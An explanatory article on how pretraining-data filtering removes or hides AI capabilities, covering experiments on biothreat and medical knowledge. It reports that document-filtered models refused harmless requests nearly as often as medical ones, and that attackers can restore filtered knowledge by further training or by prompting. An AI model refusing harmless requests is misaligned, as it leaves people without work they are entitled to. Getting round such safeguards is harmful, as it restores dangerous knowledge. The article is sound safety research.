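# How changes in training data can remove AI capabilities, and how outsiders can detect it

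## How does training data give a model a capability?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its other abilities, such as answering questions and writing code, come from this ability to predict. The model learns facts through training, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of text, called the corpus.

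A developer who changes the training data therefore changes the model. Leaving documents out, known as data filtering or scrubbing, can weaken an ability, and so can replacing human writing with text from another model. The weakening may be a deliberate reduction or an incidental loss, a by-product of a change made for another purpose that the developer may never notice. From outside, the two can look alike, and it can be just as hard to tell whether the ability is gone or only hidden.

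### From web crawl to finished model

Most developers publish little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, publishes nearly all of its own, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes stage by stage how the institute made its Olmo 3 models.

Pretraining comes first and uses over 90% of the computing. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and Wikipedia (0.04% of the mix). The resulting base model continues text fluently but has had little training in answering requests. Mid-training follows, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a short stage trains the model to handle long documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term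 "mid-training" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, while *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of annealing phases with better data and adjusted training schedules.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The model imitates example answers, learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then practises on tasks with answers that a program can check. Developers also use this stage to teach it to refuse some requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a further step, in which the developer builds the model into a product with a chat interface, web access and perhaps a separate filter that blocks harmful requests or answers without changing the model's weights.

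Most filtering happens before pretraining, the stage that uses most of the text. Replacement with synthetic text comes later, at least at the Allen Institute. Ettinger and colleagues describe the pretraining mix as natural data, but the mid-training sources they label synthetic add up to about 57 billion of that stage's 100 billion tokens. Outsiders mostly cannot tell whether the largest commercial developers divide natural and synthetic data between the stages in the same way.

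### Kinds of filter

The crudest filters are blocklists of web addresses, which remove whole sites, and keyword lists, which remove every document that contains a listed word. Lists take very little computation to run over billions of pages, but they ignore context. A keyword list that includes "virus" removes a guide to cleaning an infected laptop as well as a laboratory protocol. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues combined a blocklist for spam and adult sites with rules of thumb for removing pages that were too short or too long, full of symbols, repetitive, or not in English. These steps cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion before any sorting by topic.

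Removing duplicates then took out three quarters of the remainder and left 9.7 billion documents. This is largely routine cleanup, but it also changes how often each fact appears in the training data, because a statement copied across a thousand pages may now appear once. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put some repetition back, with up to seven copies of the pages they rated best.

A trained classifier is a small model that scores each document, for instance on how likely it is to be about medicine. It can catch a medical text that contains none of the words on a keyword list. It also misses some target documents and flags some harmless ones, and the developer has to choose a cut-off score. A stricter cut-off catches more of the target documents (higher recall) but also removes more harmless text (lower precision).

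A quality filter uses the same method to measure how closely a page resembles a chosen sample of good writing, whatever its subject. Ettinger and colleagues used collections of instructions, plain-language explanations and chat conversations as their good examples, and ordinary web text as the bad ones, so "quality" here means roughly "reads like a helpful answer". The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) defines an example as high quality if devoting training budget to it improves the target objective. Such a filter does not protect abilities that nobody included among the targets.

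All of these act on whole documents or long passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. With loss masking, the unwanted tokens stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a blank marker replaces the tokens, so they never enter the context. Part of the motivation came from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which unexpectedly learned some basic French from phrases quoted in its English training documents. A document filter would have to discard a whole English page to remove one French sentence.

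### Measuring what a model has learned

The basic measure is prediction loss, which is the average of −log₂ *p* over the tokens of a test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and one quarter gives 2 bits, so lower is better. Ettinger and colleagues compute a version of this loss on the correct answers to test questions, dividing by the length of the answer in bytes. Loss changes smoothly, which makes it useful for small models that still fail every question.

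Loss is a poor measure of whether a model has learned rare facts, because it is an average that they hardly change. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained pairs of small models on the same invented biographies, using normal arithmetic for one and coarse 4-bit arithmetic for the other. Their final losses differed by about half a percent, but the 4-bit model needed 1.32 times as many exposures to learn the same facts. Factual recall can even collapse without a rise in loss. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model went through a set of documents 100 times. Its loss fell and levelled off, while its factual recall peaked within the first five passes and then collapsed.

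Multiple-choice accuracy is easier to interpret, as long as the reader knows the chance level, which is the score expected from guessing (25% with four options). The smaller Olmo 3 base model scores 48.3% on MedMCQA, a set of four-option Indian medical entrance questions, which is about 23 points above chance. Scores vary more by luck on small tests, and guessing on 100 questions will often score between 21% and 29%. Scores also depend on the format. On Natural Questions, a collection of factual queries, the same model scores 32.6% when it has to write the answer and 69.4% when it only has to pick one. Some of that gap comes from lucky guesses, and some from questions where the model can recognise the right answer but cannot produce it unaided.

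### How knowledge depends on exposure

Web text covers some subjects far more than others. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the corpus of an earlier Allen Institute model. The United States, France and a few others come up very often, and the vast majority far less. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on rarely mentioned knowledge and finds that models still fail persistently on it, even though scaling has raised average performance.

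In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues compared models' accuracy on factual questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. For a question such as which city Dante was born in, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

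Humans were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that models don't do worse on these questions simply because they are harder. To test whether the documents caused the difference in model accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues deleted every document they had matched to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model again from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many documents. It barely changed on those with few, because the original model had not known the answers either. The document counts are rough, since only about 60% of the matched documents checked by hand contained anything relevant to the question.

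A model's knowledge can fall more abruptly than that curve suggests as the share of relevant text shrinks. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented several hundred thousand people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed their biographies into ordinary web text in varying proportions. A 410-million-parameter model, given a larger set of biographies, remembered almost nothing when they made up 30% of the mix or less, but recalled about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. More training did not make up for a low proportion. A 70-million-parameter model still scored near zero after seeing each biography about 3,000 times at a 20% share.

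This seems to conflict with Lu and Zhang, whose small models learned invented facts from natural text after 10 to 100 exposures. A fact's share of the training data probably matters as well as the number of times it appears. Three thousand appearances in a run of 512 billion tokens come to about 6 per billion. Lu and Zhang's run was one billion tokens long, so their facts appeared 10 to 100 times per billion. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that share explains the results. If share does matter, a developer can remove a fact from a model without deleting any data, by adding enough text about other things.

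Gu and colleagues explain the cliff as a packing problem. A model has limited capacity *M*, and training spends it where it lowers the loss most. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity as *C* + *A*·*M*^(−α). One more unit of capacity spent on web text then lowers the loss by α*A*·*M*^(−α−1). Spent on storing a fact, that unit lowers the loss roughly in proportion to how often the fact comes up. The fact is worth storing only if its frequency beats the first figure, which gives a threshold

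*f* ∝ 1 / *M*^(α+1).

Bigger models have lower thresholds, which fall as a power of model size. The exponent was 1.28 when predicted from the web-text loss curve and 1.15 in the biographies experiment. Real corpora mix easy and hard material, so Gu and colleagues expect the jump to blur across a whole dataset but still hold for single facts. Individual facts sometimes break this pattern. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked facts through training, reports that models forgot some facts with more than 1,000 mentions and learned some with ten or fewer.

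### What a filter does to a subject

If one subject makes up 0.01% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the corpus contains 1 billion tokens on that subject. A filter that catches 90% of them leaves 100 million, or perhaps 100,000 pages at a thousand tokens each.

A hundred thousand pages may be enough to teach a model the outline of the subject, but the effect on individual facts depends on how often they appeared before filtering. The model will probably still learn a fact that appeared on 20,000 of the original pages and now appears on about 2,000. Rare facts, such as one that appeared on 40 pages and now appears on 4, are lost first because they had few repetitions to begin with. Based on the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured, a model would have to be about seven times larger to make up for a tenfold cut in frequency. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) provides another rough comparison: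 a one-billion-parameter model needed about 0.003% of its training data to be devoted to a single invented text to learn that text's facts robustly, and the whole filtered subject now has a third of that share. Larger models need less, so neither figure transfers directly to a commercial system.

The arithmetic also holds only if the filter removes text evenly across the subject. Real filters miss the text that looks least like the target, such as an aside in a news story, a forum thread in slang, or a paragraph in a biography. The remaining text probably covers well-known facts more than technical detail, which would make the loss of rare facts worse than the tenfold figure implies.

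Filtering out one subject is much less likely to remove a skill that many subjects share. People work through proportions in cookery, pharmacy, surveying and finance, so deleting one of these barely changes how much practice the model gets. But learning a skill still depends on how often the model sees it. Gu and colleagues controlled how often their models saw examples of calculating the slope of a line, and found the same kind of threshold as for biographies. A model can therefore lose a technique that appears only in the filtered subject as easily as it can lose any rare fact.

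### Missing and hidden

A capability is something a model can do when someone prompts it well or gives it a little extra training, while default behaviour is what it does without either. Default behaviour may not reveal a capability, just as a hotel clerk's habit of greeting every guest in English doesn't show whether the clerk also speaks good Portuguese.

A capability is missing if the model never learned it or if nothing usable remains in its weights. No prompt will bring it out, just as no request will get Portuguese from a clerk who never studied it. A capability is hidden if it is still in the weights but ordinary use or testing does not show it, as when a clerk speaks Portuguese but the manager has ordered English only.

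Whether a capability is more likely to be missing or hidden depends on the stage at which a developer intervenes. Rathi and Radford argue that pretraining gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately and that post-training only draws them out in usable form. On that view, withholding text from pretraining and every later stage tends to leave a capability missing, while refusal training tends to hide one. The distinction is not always clear, because a filter that lets through a tenth of the text on a subject can leave fragments of a capability. GPT-2's French was one such fragment. It appeared when a prompt supplied the right context, but a tester who wrote to the model only in English would have concluded that it was missing.

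## What does a model lose when a subject is removed on purpose?

The most direct way to learn what a filter removes is to train the same model twice, once on the full corpus and once on the filtered one. If the two runs match in size, length and settings, a large difference between the models almost certainly comes from the missing text. Such matched models are rare because every comparison means paying for pretraining again. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained theirs under a computing contract worth $476,000, even though those models are small by commercial standards.

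### Biothreat knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, which trains and releases open models, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford wanted a model that anyone could download and modify without gaining help towards a biological weapon. They avoided testing weapons knowledge itself by using a proxy, published science that a person would need to know before attempting such a weapon.

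Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web pages. Mid-training used the other 50 billion, half from more web text and half from scientific papers, Wikipedia and worked instructions. The filtered models had a smaller corpus, so they went through it slightly more than once to reach the same 550 billion tokens.

To build the filter, O'Brien and colleagues used a larger model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target subject, then pruned the list to 6,178 terms. The "strong" filter dropped every document that contained two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents. The "weak" filter treated pretraining text the same way, but in mid-training a trained classifier checked the flagged documents and removed only 4.96% of all mid-training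 documents. The researchers filled the resulting gap with flagged documents that the classifier had not removed, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

The test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of nearly 1,300 four-option questions written by subject experts. Plain accuracy on it is misleading because many answers can be guessed without reading the question. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly and kept 868. The strongly filtered model still scored 49% on the dropped questions, so an evaluator who kept them would have credited it with knowledge it mostly lacks.

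They also ran a version that hides the options, called a cloze test. The evaluation program computes the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer as a continuation of the question, corrects for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. The model can't compare the options, which rules out most test-taking tricks.

| Test (accuracy, %) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
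|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat proxy, multiple choice (chance 25) | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biothreat proxy, cloze (chance 25) | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

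The strong filter reduced the model to chance on the cloze test, but on multiple choice the model kept more than half of its margin over chance. Some of that remaining margin probably reflects real but partial knowledge, and some may reflect guessing skill that the screening missed.

The filtered models might also have done badly because the filter had removed exam questions, so the models were less familiar with the format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, from which the keyword filter had removed the target subject. Both models gained about two points and the gap between them stayed the same, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

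O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the target papers with false information and mixed the results into mid-training, hoping to suppress the subject further. Scores on the biothreat questions often went up instead. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology, even when false, helped the model exploit patterns in the questions. Scores on a test like this can therefore change by a few points without any change in the model's knowledge.

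The general scores barely changed, except on LAMBADA, where the weakly filtered model gained seven points. Removing virology is unlikely to have improved reading comprehension, so the gain probably reflects ordinary variation between training runs. In that case, the 1.7-point fall on MMLU under the strong filter also deserves little weight.

### What went out with the target

The keyword list caught 98% of the target documents in a labelled test set that included web pages, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target. Target documents make up a much smaller share of ordinary web text than of that test set, so the proportion of false alarms in the real corpus was probably higher. Even the weak filter, which used a classifier, removed a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programming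 question about protecting C# code from reverse engineering.

Losing some text on basketball, oil and C# would do little damage, because the web has plenty more. Harmless biology is at greater risk, because the list of terms included "immunosuppressive therapies", "memory B cells" and the brand name of a common DNA extraction kit, which all appear in everyday medical and laboratory writing.

O'Brien and colleagues chose MMLU's high-school and college biology questions as a test of benign biology. They left out its virology and medical genomics questions because these overlap with the target, so the test omits the harmless knowledge most likely to be affected. They describe the effect on general capabilities as minor, but their results tables give only the overall MMLU score. The two biology subjects are 2 of 57, and if all subjects count equally, a 20-point fall in both would lower the overall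 score by only 0.7 points. A stable MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that a model kept its knowledge of an adjacent subject.

In the article accompanying *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's researchers wrote that they were surprised that removing about a tenth of a model's training documents did so little visible damage. They concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. This optimism is reasonable for broad abilities but less convincing for specialist knowledge that appears mainly in the removed papers.

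### Anthropic's weapons filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to filter out whole documents, tried several cut-offs, and drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples.

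They report that filtering cut performance on a harmful-capability test by 33%. The test consisted of WMDP questions, and accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is only 2.9 points. The 33% refers to the margin over the 25% that random guessing would score:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

The filtered model lost about a third of the margin. Each accuracy is uncertain by 0.4 points, so the true loss could plausibly be from 28% to 39%. By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 42% of the margin on multiple choice and all of it on the cloze test.

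The formula assumes that a model with no knowledge would score 25%. This is doubtful for WMDP, since always choosing the longest answer on its biology questions would have scored higher than even Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model. If some of the remaining 5.8 points come from test-taking tricks, the filter removed more than a third of the actual knowledge.

At the chosen cut-off, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on prose, code, mathematics, general exam questions, or harmless chemistry and biology. The mathematics results were noisy, with filtering helping at some cut-offs and hurting at others. When the filter was too aggressive, scores on harmless chemistry and biology fell most. Because this test directly measured the subjects closest to the target, it is better evidence than a general exam average that a moderate filter can spare them. But the filter also had a milder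 effect on the target, and neighbouring subjects are easier to spare when much of the target knowledge survives.

The effect of a filter is hard to predict. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on sample documents written by a language model, and a large model following written instructions did best. They then used it to recheck the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. A model trained with this combined filter did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the model-written samples. A developer can therefore announce a filter, and even publish good accuracy figures for its classifier, without having weakened the capability.

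### Medicine and the compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford tried to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology, the adjacent domain. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text and compared document filtering with the two token-level methods, loss masking and removal.

A rise in prediction loss on medical articles is hard to interpret by itself, because a tenth of a bit can be a lot or a little. Rathi and Radford convert it into compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model. The conversion has four steps:

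1. Train unfiltered models of increasing size and plot each one's loss on medical text against its training compute. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall roughly on a line.
2. Train a filtered model with compute *C*<sub>filtered</sub> and measure its loss on the same medical text.
3. Find the point on the unfiltered line with that loss and read off its compute, *C*<sub>match</sub>.
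4. Divide. The compute slowdown is *C*<sub>filtered</sub> / *C*<sub>match</sub>.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30, meaning that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. Token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000. Neither method makes the training run itself take longer.

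Rathi and Radford increased the number of training tokens in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model about 5.5 times smaller, with some 330 million parameters, and a slowdown of 7,000 to one about 84 times smaller, with around 20 million. The smallest model in the series is well above 20 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extrapolating the unfiltered line beyond the models used to fit it. It is safer to treat that figure as a very large factor than as a measurement as precise as the 30.

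Another reason for caution is that, after token removal, a model's loss on medical articles would rise from unfamiliar vocabulary alone. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a similar problem with loss masking, which acts directly on the quantity they measure, so they also gave their largest models exams. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one Indian and one American. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering on the American set and on MMLU's medical subjects, but the difference was nowhere near 200-fold. Once a model is near chance, further loss of knowledge can't lower its score much.

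The free-response results separate the methods more clearly. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, grade answers to health questions that people commonly search for. According to their main text, token filtering made answers ten times less correct and four times less coherent and relevant, but the chart caption gives factors of up to 20 for correctness and three for the other two. For correctness, the tenfold figure is more cautious and the better one to use. Some answers were fluent but false, and others were circular. One began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The same models showed no major decline on ordinary instructions with no medical content.

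Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology exam questions but left scores in other sciences and the humanities unchanged. Some loss in biology is hard to avoid because the boundary between medicine and biology is partly arbitrary. In a separate series of 521-million-parameter models, Rathi and Radford filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When token filtering and document filtering reduced performance in medicine equally, token filtering reduced performance in biology less. Stricter filtering made the models worse at everything.

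A model that has lost a subject can still distinguish it from other subjects. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations and found that these could tell medical from non-medical words almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. In the filtered models, however, the classifiers did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. Filtered models seem to represent medicine as unfamiliar without separating its branches.

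Removing a subject from the training data affects how a model behaves after refusal training. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals elsewhere. The document-filtered model refused harmless requests nearly as often as medical ones. So a filtered model may refuse a question it couldn't have answered anyway, and a user who sees only the refusal would reasonably assume the model has the knowledge.

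### Knowledge that filtering does not keep out

Filtering limits what a model remembers, but has much less effect on how well it can use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly matched the unfiltered model when they had it. EleutherAI notes that a small gap remained, perhaps because background knowledge helps a model use a text.

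A model with web search can often find the text missing from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little in this case, because a person could use the same search tool directly. Their argument holds for looking up a fact, but it is less persuasive when the task requires finding, comparing and combining many technical sources, because that is where a capable model would help most.

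A model might also work out what the filter removed, because general chemistry, laboratory methods and news reports may together imply much of what a removed paper stated. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier identifies text about the subject, while the text that most improves a capability may look unrelated. They also note that a model trained with loss masking may still form useful representations of the masked words. None of these experiments measured how much a model can reconstruct through deliberate reasoning. The small models they used would have been poor subjects for such a test, since more capable models are more likely to succeed at it.

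Anthropic has since tried separating knowledge inside the model without changing the training data. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), which Anthropic developed with the research company AE Studio. GRAM adds groups of extra neurons to every layer, one group for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text, for example, updates only the virology neurons. The developer can later delete that group or keep it for trusted users. With four subjects, one training run yields 16 possible versions of the model.

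At every model size tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering the subject out. Anthropic measured this only through next-token prediction and has not used GRAM in any production model. If a developer adopted it, outsiders testing the public version would learn little about the version that selected customers receive.

Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use skills may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. This would limit both filtering and GRAM, even with better classifiers. The successful experiments mostly involved subjects with their own vocabulary and literature, such as virology and clinical medicine. By contrast, finding a security flaw in a program takes much the same understanding of code as fixing one. Removing GRAM's cybersecurity module raised the loss on cybersecurity text,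 but that doesn't show that the model became worse at finding flaws.

### From small models to frontier ones

Filtered models still improve at the target subject as compute increases, only more slowly than unfiltered ones. The compute slowdown grew with model size in Rathi and Radford's experiments, and in Anthropic's the difference between keeping a module and deleting it widened up to 5 billion parameters. These trends seem favourable, but a larger filtered model can have a larger slowdown and still know more about the subject than a smaller one.

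Suppose a developer trains a filtered model with 100,000 times the compute of the 1.8-billion-parameter one. If the slowdown stayed at 7,000-fold, this model would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 14 times the small model's compute. With document filtering and a 30-fold slowdown, it would match an unfiltered model trained with more than 3,000 times the small model's compute. The slowdown would probably be larger at that scale, which would lower both figures, but nobody knows by how much. A filter that leaves a small model scoring at chance could leave a large one scoring well above it.

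The trend might also reverse. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses, or from a few examples in the prompt. The threshold that Gu and colleagues measured is consistent with this, since larger models retain rarer facts. Classifiers may also become a bottleneck. Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and a developer at the frontier has no such model.

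OpenAI's evidence from a much stronger model, gpt-oss, is less encouraging. EleutherAI cites gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI released in 2025, as a model whose developer reports filtering for safety, but adds that no such developer has described its methods or measured the effect precisely. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological threat tasks, with web browsing available. It remained below o3, a closed OpenAI model, but may have slightly exceeded other open-weight models. Filtering therefore did not keep gpt-oss clearly behind its open competitors under those conditions. The filter may have removed little, or the added training and browsing may have made up for a real loss, and the comparison doesn't show which. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did resist further training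 on the target subject, though at a much smaller scale.

A post on O'Brien's page on the forum LessWrong predicts that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". It argues that attackers can train an open model on the missing subject or put the information in the prompt, and that more capable models will make better use of either.

The measured losses also started from a low baseline. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 43% on the screened biothreat questions, while Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size with far more training, scored 65%. The study's models had not been post-trained as assistants and answered questions one at a time. Such experiments show that filtering can remove factual recall in small models, but they provide almost no evidence about long tasks in which a model searches, plans and corrects its own mistakes.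 A frontier model could do badly on the biothreat questions and still manage much of that work.

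## What do quality, toxicity and copyright filters remove by accident?

The filters in the previous section targeted particular subjects. Developers discard far more text for other reasons. For example, it may be badly written, make a model more abusive, or come from a website that refuses permission. Filtering for these reasons can also remove useful text.

Some researchers have only counted what a filter removes from a dataset. Others have trained models on the remaining text, and the models don't always change as expected from the counts.

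### How a quality filter decides what is good

A quality filter uses a classifier to keep the pages that most resemble a reference sample of good text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually train this classifier. A program turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content (384 numbers in this study). The classifier learns to tell reference documents from ordinary web documents by training on an equal mix of the two, and it scores each document from 0 to 1.

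A perfect classifier would give a document *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) / (*p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) + *p*<sub>web</sub>(*x*)),

where *p*<sub>ref</sub> is how common that sort of document is in the reference sample and *p*<sub>web</sub> is how common it is on the web. Suppose recipes make up 10% of both, while geometry proofs make up 2% of the reference sample and 0.1% of the web. Recipes score 0.5 and proofs score about 0.95. A strict cut-off keeps the proofs and drops the recipes, even though the reference sample contains five times as many recipes. The filter favours text that is more common in the sample than on the web, so it can discard text that is perfectly typical of the sample.

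The classifier also learns any other difference between the two sets of documents. One of the reference samples was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with model-written answers. Its documents are shorter than most web pages, so the classifier learned to treat shortness as quality. Changing which OpenOrca documents it learned from did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when Nait Saada and colleagues compared them with web documents of similar length. A developer who hadn't checked for the bias would have discarded long documents without knowing it.

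### What quality filtering improves and what it costs

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text chosen with five reference samples, keeping smaller and smaller fractions of the crawl but always enough to avoid repeating any text. Their main test was ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. With four of the samples, accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter. With the fifth, a collection of mathematical web pages, accuracy fell back at the strictest setting, probably because the selected text had become too specialised.

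They also measured prediction loss on the reference samples. As the filters became stricter, this loss kept falling only when the sample was ARC-Easy. For the other samples it fell at first and then rose, though it should have kept falling if the filter worked by finding more text like the sample. Models trained on data from the strictest filters based on OpenOrca and on KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-heavy web text, were worse at predicting those samples than models trained on the unfiltered crawl.

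To find out why, the researchers sorted KnowledgePile's documents into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, models kept improving on the top-scoring group, but their loss rose sharply on the bottom group, which contains the reference documents that look most like ordinary web pages. Stricter filtering had therefore made the models worse at predicting ordinary-looking text, including text that the developer had chosen as a good example.

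The science questions in ARC-Easy did not reveal this, because they resemble the top-scoring documents. A developer who watched only that test would have concluded that stricter filtering was better. But a rise in loss isn't the same as a lost skill, and Nait Saada and colleagues did not identify any particular skill that the models lost. Models this small fail most harder tests regardless of the filtering.

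They recommend using quality filters to remove bad text at scale and warn against using them to select a tiny "golden" subset. In another experiment that supports this, they trained models on text from separate bands of OpenOrca-based scores. Models trained on middling text predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5% itself, perhaps because the middle band is more varied. They also found that no reference sample gave the best results on every test, so the choice of sample favours some abilities over others.

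An older and larger set of experiments found that filtering could lower models' scores on actual questions. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, varying the age, sources or filtering of the text. Their quality classifier used Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as examples of good text. They applied it to C4, a widely used collection of English web pages. They trained each model further on the test tasks before scoring it, so any difference in scores had persisted through that extra training.

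The table gives the change, in percent, in question-answering score compared with a model trained on all of C4. The last row is for a filter that removed the *least* toxic pages.

| Filter | Text kept | Web | Books | Biomedical | Academic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild quality filter | 91% | +0.7 | −2.2 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +2.5 |
| Strict quality filter | 46% | +0.8 | −6.7 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
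| Mild toxicity filter | 95% | −1.1 | −0.6 | −3.0 | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| Strict toxicity filter | 61% | −4.4 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −0.3 | −2.7 |
| Least toxic pages removed | 92% | −1.4 | +3.8 | +0.7 | +4.9 | +1.7 |

At both settings, the quality filter raised the overall score but lowered scores on questions about books, even though books were among its good examples. Nobody could have predicted this from the classifier's description. Biomedical and academic questions gained the most from the mild filter, although biomedical and academic papers got low quality scores in the Pile, a second corpus that Longpre and colleagues examined. A forecaster relying on those quality scores would have expected filtering to damage both fields. This comparison is loose, because the filtered models learned from C4, which is made of web pages, and the low quality scores belong to research papers in the Pile.

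### What changes when compute is plentiful

Most quality-filter experiments test which text to use when a developer has only enough computing power to train on some of it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested how good a model can get from a fixed pool of web text with unlimited computing power. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest kept about half of the tokens and the strictest 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version for an increasing number of passes through the text, and measured loss on three other collections of text.

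Filtering nearly always helped the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters, and results from the raw pool showed no sign of catching up with those from four of the five filtered versions. From 330 million parameters upwards, the raw pool gave better results than all five once training had gone on long enough, and larger models reached this crossover sooner. This was true even of the version that only had non-English pages removed, although the test texts were in English. Results on three question sets were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

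A strict filter leaves so little text that a model soon runs through all of it, which could have explained the whole result. Mohri and colleagues therefore gave the strictest filter 100 million tokens, about seven times as much text as before, and training on the raw pool still worked better. They also mixed in extra web documents with their words shuffled. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the shuffled text than without it, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as other text. They expected that mix to help too with more training. A model can still learn from a shuffled page that "Paris" and "France" appear together.

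So the pages that filters discard contain something that a large enough model can use. The experiments don't show which facts or skills are involved, since the main measure was average loss, which rare knowledge barely affects. Nor do they mean that developers are currently wrong to filter, because bigger pools need disproportionately more training before raw text outperforms filtered text. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion.

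Mohri and colleagues extend this trend to the 240 trillion tokens of a full Common Crawl collection and estimate that training on unfiltered data would beat using one standard filter at around 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations. They put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10<sup>29</sup> by 2030. The estimate extrapolates from pools of up to 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times larger, so the exact figure is very uncertain. It also assumes pretraining without synthetic data or later training stages.

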